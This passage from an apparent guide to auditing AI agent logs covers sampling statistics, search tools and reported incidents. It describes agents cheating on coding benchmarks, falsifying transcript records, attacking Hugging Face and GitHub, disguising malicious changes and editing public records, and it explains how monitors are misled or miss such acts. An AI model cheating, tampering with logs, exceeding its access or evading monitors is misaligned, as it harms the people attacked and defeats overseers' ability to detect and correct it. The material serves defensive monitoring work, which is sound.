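A team can also pass a bad search by sampling until a sample contains no relevant documents. In Roitblat's method, if a sample contains a relevant document, the team fixes the search and draws another sample. He notes that this adds a small chance of error, which a higher confidence level can offset. But the chance is not small if the fixes do little. If the true elusion rate stays at 0.1%, each sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no relevant documents, and the chance that at least one of five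 samples contains none is 23%.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) proved in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that a common stopping rule makes teams stop too early on average. Under the rule, a team keeps estimating how much it has found and stops as soon as the estimate reaches the target. In their example, a team with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents from a very large collection will on average have found only 45% when it stops. The credentials team should therefore decide on the number of samples before it starts and report every sample it drew, including those that contained a leak.

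### Why not estimate sensitivity directly?

Reading a random sample of the whole log would avoid most of these problems. Staff would find the leaks in the sample, then check how many of them the pipeline had reported. The difficulty is the number of transcripts they would have to read. To estimate a share to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, they need about 385 real leaks:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

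The 0.5 is the worst case, where the pipeline finds half of the leaks. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point out in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that if 1% of documents are relevant, finding 385 of them takes a sample of about 38,500. Reviewing that sample at ten minutes per document would take over 6,400 hours. Leaks are probably far rarer than 1%, so the team relies on planted ones.

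Borrowing a sample size from another problem doesn't help either. Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" among lawyers on the number 2,399, a sample size large enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. For the company, 2 percentage points is 3,720 transcripts, so such a loose estimate would be useless for rare leaks.

### Disease surveys and clustered leaks

Veterinary authorities use the rule-of-three equation to show that a region is free of a disease. They can't test every animal, and no sample can prove that no animal is infected. They therefore choose a design prevalence, the level of infection that the survey must be able to detect, and test enough animals to have, say, a 95% chance of finding at least one case if infection is at that level. In the formula, s is now the sensitivity of the blood test. Vets follow up positive results with further tests, much as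 the company's staff check flags, so one false alarm does not end a region's disease-free status.

Infected animals tend to cluster in herds, because a disease that enters a herd usually spreads within it. Leaks may cluster too. Transluce's cases of weakened review did, and so did the runs in Anthropic's July incidents.

Clustering does not change the limit of 186 if staff draw transcripts one by one from the whole pile, because the chance of a clean sample then depends only on how many transcripts contain a leak. Clustering still matters when interpreting the limit, since 186 leaking transcripts could come from 186 separate faults or from one badly configured agent.

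The limit does fail if staff draw transcripts in groups. Suppose that they pick 30 developers at random and read 100 transcripts from each, because it is quicker to learn how one person works. If one developer's agents never leak, the second hundred transcripts from that developer would add very little. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

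Here m is the number of transcripts from each developer. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two transcripts from the same developer are than two from different developers. It is 0 if there is no clustering and 1 if a developer's transcripts either all contain leaks or all lack them. If m is 100 and ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 transcripts give about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the limit rises from 186 to about 2,030. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 30. The team won't know ρ for leaks if it has found none, but it can calculate ρ for something more common, such as expired keys, and use that as a rough guide.

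Vets make use of clustering by sampling herds first, then animals within each herd. If a disease usually infects at least 20% of the animals in an infected herd, a perfect test on 14 animals will detect it about 96% of the time, because 0.8^14 is 0.044. With a test that catches 90% of infected animals, they need to test 16 for about the same chance. To have a 95% chance of detecting a disease present in 1% of herds, they then need to sample 312 herds, compared with 299 if they never missed an infected herd.

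The company could do the same with agent configurations, the combinations of instructions, tools and permissions that agents run with. Suppose the log covers 500 configurations and a faulty one would leak in 20% of its sessions. Reading 14 sessions from each would take 7,000 transcripts and give a 96% chance of catching any given faulty configuration, if readers missed nothing. It would probably not catch an agent that leaked only once.

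### The chance that a single leak happened

The company's original question was whether any agent sent a credential outside, and one leak is enough to make the answer yes. A random sample is a poor way to look for one leak. The table uses the rule of three and ten minutes of reading per transcript:

| Set-aside transcripts read, all clean | Upper limit on transcripts with a leak | Chance that the sample would include the leak if there was only one | Hours of reading |
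|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,860 | 0.16% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 186 | 1.6% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 19 | 16% | 5,000 |

To have a 95% chance of including the only leak, staff would have to read 95% of the pile, or 176,700 transcripts.

For a single leak, the team should use the sensitivity that it measured with planted leaks. The log holds transcripts for 98% of the month's sessions, and the pipeline reported 72% of the planted leaks. If a leak was equally likely in every session, the chance that the search would have reported it is:

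0.98 × 0.72 = 0.71

The team put the chance of a leak at 10% before the search. By Bayes' rule, a null result lowers it to:

0.10 × (1 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.71) = 0.032, or 3.2%

The 500 hours of reading barely change this. If a missed leak is as likely to be in the set-aside pile as the planted ones were, and readers catch 90% of leaks, the clean sample lowers the probability from 3.17% to 3.14%. The assumptions matter much more:

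| Assumption | Chance that the search would report the leak | Probability of a leak after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 71% | 3.2% |
| Sensitivity is at the bottom of its interval, 62.5% | 61% | 4.1% |
| A leak is ten times as likely in a session without a transcript | 60% | 4.3% |
| The suspected leak involves two agents, for which sensitivity was 20% | 20% | 8.2% |
| The team thought the chance of a leak was 50% | 71% | 22.7% |

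A limit of 186 transcripts seems far too high when the chance of any leak is 3.2%. If the search had a 71% chance of reporting each leak, independently of the others, it would miss both of two leaks 9% of the time and all of three leaks only 2.6% of the time. Under that assumption, a null result would already make three or more leaks implausible.

The difference comes from what each calculation assumes. The 71% is correct only if real leaks resemble the planted ones and the pipeline doesn't miss them all for the same reason. Suppose that one developer's agents encoded every key in a format the filter can't detect. The pipeline would miss all of those leaks, whether there were one or 150, and the 71% would not apply to them. The limit of 186 is much higher because it assumes nothing about whether the filter can detect leaks. It requires only that the draw was random and that readers would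 recognise a leak when they saw one, so it still holds if the planted leaks were unrealistic.

The two results therefore suit different decisions. The 3.2% figure helps a team decide whether to replace every key or warn customers, where even one leak matters and the team has to weigh its probability against the drawbacks of acting. The limit of 186 is more useful for deciding whether the filter is safe to keep using, or whether leaks could be happening routinely without the pipeline detecting them. Readers of the logs may also notice kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

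### Estimating misses from two searches

When a search finds something, a second, independent search lets you estimate how much the first one missed. The calculation is the same as for comparing two lists of sessions, but uses findings instead. The company's search found no leaks of working keys, so there is nothing to compare, but the team also recorded expired and test keys that agents sent outside. Suppose the pipeline found 20 of these, and a second group, using its own filter and a different model, found 15, including 12 of the same 20.

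The pipeline found 12 of the second group's 15 cases, or 80%, which implies a total of 25:

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two searches together found 23 different cases, so they missed about two. This is also evidence about working keys, because a transcript seldom shows whether a key has expired. A pipeline that misses an expired key would probably miss a working one sent in the same way.

Small numbers make the estimate imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 out of 15 is 55% to 93%. At 55%, the total would be about 36 cases, with 13 missed. Staff also have to confirm every finding and match the two lists carefully, because one case recorded under two session identifiers would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

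As with the lists of sessions, shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and readers can't detect this from the figures. Suppose that agents sent another 15 expired keys inside compressed files, which neither search opens. The two searches would still find 20 and 15 cases with 12 in common, so the estimate would still be 25, but the true total would be 40 and the searches would have missed 17 cases instead of two. Two language models with similar training, reading the same transcripts with similar prompts, are likely to share many blind spots. A better second search would start from different records, such as the key-management system's list of keys used from an unfamiliar address. If the two searches tend to find different kinds of cases, such as those in short sessions and those in long ones, they will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

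## Looking for misbehaviour nobody thought to ask about

So far, the credentials team has only calculated figures about leaked credentials. If an agent deleted a customer's backups last month, the search would still find nothing, because nobody asked about backups. Anthropic's September answer on serious break-ins likewise did not cover the false police tip.

Wu measured how often this happens in the personal-assistant system with the silent failures. For each of the first 15 incidents, Wu asked whether the audit in place before the incident could have caught the fault. It could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit had no check for that sort of fault. The checks Wu added afterwards blocked at least part of the same class of fault in 13 cases. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes an automated observer that looks for the known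 patterns every day. In a test on four incidents that were not used to design it, the observer caught none. People had discovered about 70% of the original incidents by looking at the system's output.

### What each kind of query misses

A keyword search misses new vocabulary. If the company's filter lists forty file-transfer services and an agent uses one that opened last week, the new service's name won't make the filter pass the session on. Unless someone updates the list, it becomes less complete as tools change.

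An embedding search handles new words better because it compares meanings, but it works less well on misbehaviour that resembles ordinary work. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known faults in real software, some agents ran `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, and copied the official repair from the project's history. Programmers use this command all the time, so a search for "agent cheats on the test" would probably rank these passages well below one in which an honest agent discusses cheating.

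A language model judges each transcript against a written rubric that describes the behaviour. The rubric can be broad, but the model still has to recognise the misbehaviour. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these `git log` actions and asked whether anything was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When the researchers described the trick, it flagged the action immediately. They tried this on only one transcript, so the result doesn't show how often a model would make this mistake.

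When people don't know exactly what they are looking for, Transluce's *Search and Clustering* advises them to start with a general rubric, such as "cases of cheating", and refine it after seeing some results. A general rubric widens the search, but only to behaviour the model already classifies as cheating.

Rubrics also tend to miss harm spread over many steps that each look harmless. Suppose an agent that maintains the company's software tests lengthens a time limit on Monday, marks an unreliable test as optional on Tuesday and merges two similar tests on Wednesday. Engineers make such changes every week, so a scanner that reads one session at a time will classify each one as harmless, even though a month of them may leave the payment code untested.

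Omissions are even harder to find, because there is no passage to flag. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from problems in real agent sessions, includes cases where agents claim their tests passed without having run any. The claim looks honest, so a scanner has to check the whole session and find that the test command is missing. A rubric won't help if the deciding fact is outside the log, as with the staffing plan that an assistant shared with a new engineer.

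### Hodoscope

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope for use before anyone knows what to search for. It compares groups of agents, such as different models taking the same test, and shows a person what one group does unusually often, without classifying actions as good or bad. The researchers reason that misbehaviour is seldom spread evenly, because a model that has learned a trick will use it and other models won't.

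The software works in four steps:

1. **Summarise each action.** Hodoscope splits transcripts into single tool calls with their results. A language model describes each in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt tells it to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, so that two agents doing the same thing in different programs get nearly the same summary.
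2. **Embed the summaries.** An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE then places the summaries on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. **Compare the groups.** For every point on the map, the software estimates how densely each group's actions lie there, then calculates:

   difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

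A large positive difference means that this group does the action more than the others do. The software ranks the action with the largest difference first. It then favours actions that have a large difference and are also far from those already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't have to look at many copies of the same thing.

The researchers tried this on more than 63,000 actions from three tests of coding agents and found a previously unknown problem in one of them, Commit0. Agents in that test have to rewrite code that the test's designers removed from a software library, but the old code was still in the project's history. When Hodoscope compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models, a cluster of commands involving that history stood out. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

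The cheating in the other two was already known. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, and the SWE-bench runs came from iQuest-Coder-V1, a model that had used the `git log` trick. For all three, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would look at, in the suggested order, up to and including the first real problem. The figures are averages of ten runs:

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
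|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With cheaper models from 2024 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of the group's actions that were clear cheating | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

Removing the summaries moved the first problem on SWE-bench from rank 3 to rank 31, slightly worse than random order. This is probably because raw commands cluster by the program they refer to, not by what the agent was trying to do. Cheaper models worked about as well as the default ones, so the method seems to matter more than the quality of the models.

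The bottom row explains much of the success. If 1.1% of actions are cheating, a reviewer who picks at random will need about 90 attempts to find one. In the credentials search, a single leak would be one action among millions. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in only a few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. The comparison also weakens if every group misbehaves equally, which might happen if all the company's agents shared a bad instruction. In that case, the team could compare this month's sessions with those from before the instruction changed.

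Hodoscope analyses single actions, so it isn't well suited to finding harm that builds up over many steps. A sparse patch on its map might mean that a group skips something, but the ranking gives such patches little weight.

Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35. If the company's sessions average 50 actions each, the 196,000 transcripts contain 9.8 million actions, which would cost about $29,000 to process at the same rate. A sample of 5,000 sessions would cost about $740.

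### The Insights Generator and steps nobody took

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the AI data company Scale AI that uses several AI agents to answer an open question about a set of transcripts. Agents called scouts each read a sample, typically 50 to 200 transcripts, and propose patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each test one pattern on the full set or a large part of it and mark it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The report includes only confirmed patterns, each with a count and links to transcripts.

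In one example, agents answered very difficult exam questions, sometimes by writing Python code. Of the 112 transcripts in which an agent used Python and got the answer wrong, 94 contained code that ran without errors but modelled the problem incorrectly. A search for error messages would have missed all 94.

The scouts' instructions include a warning that "Search cannot match absence directly" and a method for finding omissions. A scout therefore imagines what an agent would have written if it had done the missing step, searches for that text, and compares the transcripts that contain it with those that don't.

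The credentials team can use this method too. The company requires agents to run a secret scanner, a program that checks files for passwords and keys, before uploading anything. The scanner always prints the same closing line, so the team searches for that line in every session with an upload:

| Who started the session | Sessions with an upload | Closing line present | Closing line absent |
|---|---|---|---|
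| A developer | 1,110 | 1,099 | 11 |
| A scheduled job | 90 | 27 | 63 |

The line is absent from 70% of the scheduled jobs but only 1% of the other sessions. When staff open some of the 63 transcripts, they find that a template for scheduled jobs leaves out the instruction to scan. The team has to search the tool results, not the agent's messages, because an agent can write that it ran the scanner when it didn't. It also has to check that the transcripts are complete, or it may conclude that an agent skipped the scan when only the record of it is missing.

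Manglik and colleagues tested whether their reports were useful. Twelve software engineers each had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Half worked from an Insights Generator report and half from a report by a simpler system, Claude Code with sub-agents. The agent's success rate rose from 27.0% to an average of 57.4% with the Insights Generator report and 43.2% with the other. On a harder set of professional tasks, neither report made much difference. When experts rated individual findings without knowing their source, the two systems scored almost the same, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

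None of this measures what the system missed. The researchers calculated how much of a reference list each report covered, but they built the list by pooling the findings of the systems they were comparing, so it would omit any pattern that every system overlooked. A long list of findings is not evidence of a thorough search either. When the researchers deleted findings from the reports that the cited transcripts did not support, the language models judging the reports usually preferred the original versions.

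A natural rule for open exploration is to stop when nothing new turns up. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated this rule, which they took from the social sciences, in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. Their system reads transcripts in batches and sorts what agents do into categories, stopping when two batches in a row add almost no new ones. On three benchmarks, its categories covered 74% to 91% of the failure types human experts had listed. It also found some the experts had not listed, such as agents taking no action when they needed to, or announcing a change of plan but never carrying it out. But on two of the benchmarks, it was still missing about a quarter of the experts' types when it stopped finding new categories.

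### Estimating what is still unseen

Good–Turing estimation puts a number on what a sample has yet to reveal. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. The team sorts a sample of n actions into types and counts the types that appear exactly once, f₁. Then:

probability that the next action is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

If 40 types appear exactly once among 5,000 actions, the estimated chance that the next action will be of a new type is 40/5,000, or 0.8%. If any one of the 5,000 actions had come last, it would have been new only if no other action shared its type, which is true of 40 of them. The next action should be new about as often, so another 1,000 actions would include about eight of types missing from the sample.

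Biologists use these methods to estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet found. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a program feeds random inputs to software to expose faults. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if testing has exposed no fault, f₁/n is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, because any fault would be a new type.

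Even if unknown misbehaviour makes up at most 0.8% of actions, it could still be a serious problem. That would allow for up to 78,400 of the month's 9.8 million actions, and one of those could be a disaster. As with a single leak, a random sample would probably miss an act that happened only once that month, because the chance that it is among the 5,000 sampled actions is about 0.05%.

The estimate can leave out concealed acts altogether. If an agent disguises a stolen file as build output, and the model sorting the actions labels the theft "shares build output", it counts as a familiar type. Böhme warns that a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of fault the testers' tools can recognise.

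The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a new way of formatting dates counts as much as a new way of deleting databases. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, point out that no sampling method can put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

Even for common and harmless acts, the answer depends on how finely the team divides the types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sorted the same data at two levels of detail. With narrow types, nearly every item was unique and the estimated chance of something new stayed close to 100%. With broader ones, the number of types was limited. The team should therefore fix its sorting rules before it counts. It should also take no more than one action from each session, because an agent's actions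 depend on one another and the formula assumes independent draws.

A team that keeps checking the estimate and stops as soon as it looks low enough may also stop when it is low only by chance. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit that remains valid however often someone checks it. They tested it on about 5,000 real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one further session in ten would contain a new type of failure. Most of these failures would be ordinary mistakes, but the result shows that such limits fall slowly.

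That figure assumes that every session has the correct label. If a language model does the labelling and misses failures, the limit will be too low. Li and colleagues correct for this by checking a random share of the model's labels, including "clean" ones. In one version, they needed to check only 896 labels but had to run 8,943 sessions.

### Using both kinds of search

A team can measure how well a targeted search works by planting examples, as with the 72% sensitivity for planted leaks. It can't do this for open exploration, because nobody can plant a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Hodoscope's ranks show how quickly a reviewer reaches a problem that is fairly common. If the reviewer looks at 200 actions and sees nothing wrong, they can't tell from the ranks what the millions of other actions contain. But exploration can find problems that a search for leaked keys would miss, such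 as the deleted backups.

If the company has to decide now whether to replace its keys, the targeted search should come first. Exploration is worth a fixed part of the budget every month, because its discoveries can become the next targeted searches:

1. Take a random sample of sessions, and add extra ones from groups that may behave differently, such as experimental agents, scheduled jobs and the newest model.
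2. Compare the groups, and decide in advance how many actions people will review from each. Do this again with the same agents in different months.
3. List the steps that agents should take before risky actions, and search for the text that those steps would leave behind.
4. Write a definition of each problem that people confirm, with examples. *TraceDance* did this with 20,000 sessions from two agent systems. One model extracted possible problems, a stronger one grouped them, and people chose which to define. They kept only recurring problems, so a team worried about rare harm should also keep serious cases that occurred once.
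5. Plant examples of the new behaviour, measure the scanner's sensitivity, and search the whole log, including earlier months.
6. Ask the people who read the elusion sample to note anything that worries them, not just leaks.

The measurement in step 5 is necessary because new examples can make a scanner worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the prompts of several monitors. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, the share of cheating transcripts caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on those particular tricks.

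Step 6 adds little work, since staff are already reading 3,000 random transcripts in full. If they find nothing objectionable, the 0.1% limit from the rule of three also applies to behaviour nobody named in advance, provided the readers would have recognised it as objectionable.

At the company, step 3 led the team to the 63 scheduled jobs that uploaded files without a scan. Staff read every file those jobs had sent and found no working keys. The team added "uploads a file without scanning it" to the next month's questions and corrected the template.

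## When the agent under review wrote the log

When the credentials team looked for uploads made without a scan, it searched for the line that the secret scanner prints, not for agents' claims to have run it. The printed line is better evidence because it normally appears only if the scanner ran.

Most transcripts mix these two kinds of text. The agent writes its reasoning, messages, commands and descriptions of code changes, and the harness adds the results of each tool call. The harness's entries are stronger evidence as long as the agent can't change the harness or the place where it stores them. Records from a system the agent can't reach, such as a network gateway, are stronger still. If an agent would write reassuring text whether or not a leak occurred, that text shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether one did.

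An agent that writes its own log may deliberately alter it. It may also record its acts correctly but describe them in a one-sided way, for example by calling a customer's server a test machine, or leave out the relevant fact without meaning to hide anything. Alteration and omission make the log less likely to contain evidence of a leak. One-sided description leaves the evidence in the log but makes a reader less likely to recognise it, so a better scanner can help far more with this problem than with alteration or omission.

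### False records in the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence on deliberate alteration comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They found some false records in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they evaluated (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). All of these were small and obvious tests, and they found no transcript in which an agent had falsified many records for a further purpose.

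Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved by the permitted route. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. Whenever the investigators saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, the agent was trying to fool this scorer, not a person. But a false record can mislead anyone who reads it, including a security team searching the log for something else.

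The agents were open about all this in their reasoning. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and a search for agents trying to disguise their reasoning found none. OpenAI estimates in its technical report that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two reports may be describing different attempts or different logs. Both groups found little sign that agents were trying to mislead human reviewers.

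### Why 7% is not a rate for agents in general

Most of Wijk and colleagues' transcripts came from a search for agents that had used an improvised message board, so they were not a random sample. Agents used the board to share ways to cheat, including ways to falsify records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board. The investigators confirmed false records in at least 96 transcripts. If there were 30,000 agents and none of the others falsified anything, the rate would be 0.3%, but the investigation did not cover the others.

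About 95% of the agents involved also ran on one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some could work for days. A coding agent fixing a build error has much less reason to falsify its log, and usually less opportunity.

Even for the selected transcripts, 7% may be too low. The investigators' first search for deception missed the false records. They found some in follow-up work and then ran a search for tampering, which still missed several cases they knew about. Subtler changes would have been harder to find.

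The investigators were also missing some of the agents' activity. They began with about 80 transcripts and later had about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so OpenAI supplied the larger set. To check whether that set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the action that wrote each one. The agent found 93 of these actions and traced six more messages to agents in the set. The investigators concluded that agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts held only a bit over 90% of it, because some ended early and others had lost passages when the agent's environment restarted.

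With 100 messages, the 95% Wilson interval for the 93% runs from 86% to 97%. A random sample of 100 connections from the gateway's records would give the credentials team a similar estimate for its own log.

### When the reader adopts the agent's view

The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent under review. In one session, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A person who read only that account would not have understood what the agent had done, even though the act was plainly recorded in the log.

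Anthropic measured a similar effect when it tested its new offline monitor on three of its own incidents. With the reasoning included, the monitor would have caught two of them but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it was misled by the model's talk of a simulation. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

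This can happen even when an agent isn't trying to evade a monitor. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these incidents. It attributes Mythos 5's claims about a simulation to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The earlier reasoning seems to have changed how the model interpreted the evidence, and it could affect a monitor in the same way.

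An agent's own account can mislead people too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had called their targets simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

Mythos 5 reasoned similarly in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where it attacked a real software project on GitHub. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the institute found the model often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a controlled experiment, found that changing only an agent's reasoning text could change AI judges' verdicts. Warning the judges reduced this effect but did not remove it.

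### Facts that never reach the reasoning

A model's reasoning may not mention what a search is meant to find. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never questioned whether it had permission to attack the systems it had found. According to Anthropic, only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated third party. A scan for doubts about permission would have found nothing, although the attack was visible in the tool calls.

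Software that processes the reasoning can also leave gaps. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that during the institute's tests this model appeared at one point to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering or account compromise. The credentials team should treat such refusals as it would a scanner's refusals and mark the affected passages as missing.

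### The discount for the credentials search

The team's 71% chance of reporting a leak, which is 0.98 × 0.72, assumes that every transcript records a leak faithfully. If a transcript would do so only half the time, and the search misses the leaks that it doesn't record faithfully, the chance falls to:

0.98 × 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.35

After a null result, the probability of a leak is then:

0.10 × (1 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.35) = 0.067, or 6.7%

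| Chance that a transcript would record the leak faithfully | Chance that the search would report the leak | Probability of a leak after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 64% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 35% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 7% | 9.4% |

The team can't get the figure in the first column from the 7% in the Hugging Face investigation. That 7% is the share of selected transcripts with at least one false record of any kind, whereas the team needs to know how often a transcript would fail to show a leak if one had happened. An agent that has leaked a key may be more likely than others to falsify its record, so the 3.7% that results from using 93% may be too low.

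Nobody has measured this for ordinary coding agents, so the team has to judge it from what the agents could do and why they might do it. An agent that sends a key by accident has no reason to hide it. If the harness runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control, the figure for accidental leaks should be close to 100%. The figure could be much lower for an experimental agent with administrator rights that knows it is breaking a rule.

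Neither the planted leaks nor the elusion sample reveals this problem. The team made sure that every planted leak was visible in its transcript, so the 72% applies only to leaks that are visible in the log. The staff who read 3,000 transcripts in full could not have recognised a leak that was not visible there. If only half of leaks are visible, the upper limit for the 186,000 set-aside transcripts rises from 207 to about 413.

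One-sided narration is easier to measure. The team can take the planted leaks that reached the scanner, add reasoning in which the agent calls the upload a harmless test, and scan them again. Suppose the scanner now flags 50 of the 80 leaks, down from 75. If the reporting step loses the same proportion as before, the pipeline's sensitivity falls from 72% to 48%. A null result would then leave a 5.6% chance of a leak, even if every record were accurate.

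### Reading the actions without the commentary

The simplest response is to scan each transcript a second time with the agent's reasoning and messages removed. For the 10,000 transcripts that passed the filter, this would cost less than reading them whole, which costs about $3,200.

The team should run both versions, not just the stripped one, and check a transcript if either raises a flag. Anthropic would probably have missed the incident involving its internal research model if that model had not noticed the harm and described it. The monitor did not flag the tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not make clear that anyone had been harmed. If each version wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts, staff will have 200 to 400 false flags to dismiss, which could take up to 67 hours.

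Removing the reasoning doesn't remove all of the agent's commentary. File names, code comments and descriptions of changes are part of its actions, and the malicious change to the Hugging Face repository had a misleading description. For the credentials search, the scanner should look at what the agent sent and where, and ignore the agent's stated purpose.

### Choosing a different reader

Asking an agent at the end of a session whether it leaked anything is a particularly weak check. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed malicious instructions. The bias was much weaker or absent when the models judged another model's actions. Telling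 a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference.

A log search normally presents the transcript in a new conversation, so it avoids much of this bias even if the scanner and the agent are the same model. A separate model is still safer, because two copies of one model may miss the same things for other reasons. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, but it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected it if it had.

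Giving the reader a different job can help as well. Anthropic also tested the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews proposed actions before they run:

| Incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Missed: flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Caught: flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
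| Internal research model | Caught, after the model put the harm into words | Would have blocked only 7% of actions |

Each reader did badly on an incident that the other handled well. Three incidents are too few to show how often this would happen. Two readers can also make the same mistake, especially if both believe the agent's explanation.

### Records outside the agent's reach

If a transcript conceals an act, no one can find it by reading the transcript, so the team also needs records that the agent did not write. According to its *Incident Report* on the GitHub case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first noticed the problem on 28 July, when its network monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. The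 network record gave them a reason to look, but they needed the transcripts to find out what the agents had done. The alert also came three days after the behaviour began on 25 July.

An agent can sometimes alter a record even when it is on somebody else's website. When people on GitHub challenged the agent's code, it edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. Records on internal systems may be vulnerable too. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored their message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially changed the copy, but can't rule it out. The credentials team should therefore copy its gateway records, as they are made, to a place where no agent has permission to write. OpenAI is adding monitoring to its research networks and to the machines that run agents.

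Outside records are most useful when the team compares them with the transcripts, as the Agent Execution Record is designed to do. To compare them, the team needs a way to match events. The Hugging Face transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. The comparison will not reveal events that are missing from both records.

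Even an imperfect outside record can offset much of the doubt about the transcripts. Suppose the transcripts would record a leak faithfully only half the time, but a check of the gateway's records would reveal 60% of leaks, whatever the agent wrote. The chance that both searches miss a leak is 0.65 × 0.4, or 26%. If neither finds anything, the probability of a leak is 2.8%, compared with 6.7% after a clean transcript search alone. This holds only if the two searches miss leaks independently. Both could miss a leak if the agent uploads a key to a site the company uses every day.

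## Writing the negative finding

The credentials team has a list of sessions, a manifest, planted leaks and an elusion sample, but the pipeline still outputs only "no suspicious activity found." Someone who sees only that line can't tell whether the search would have caught a leak. Auditors and US government agencies often have to report that they found nothing, and rules limit how they may do so.

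### "Nothing has come to our attention"

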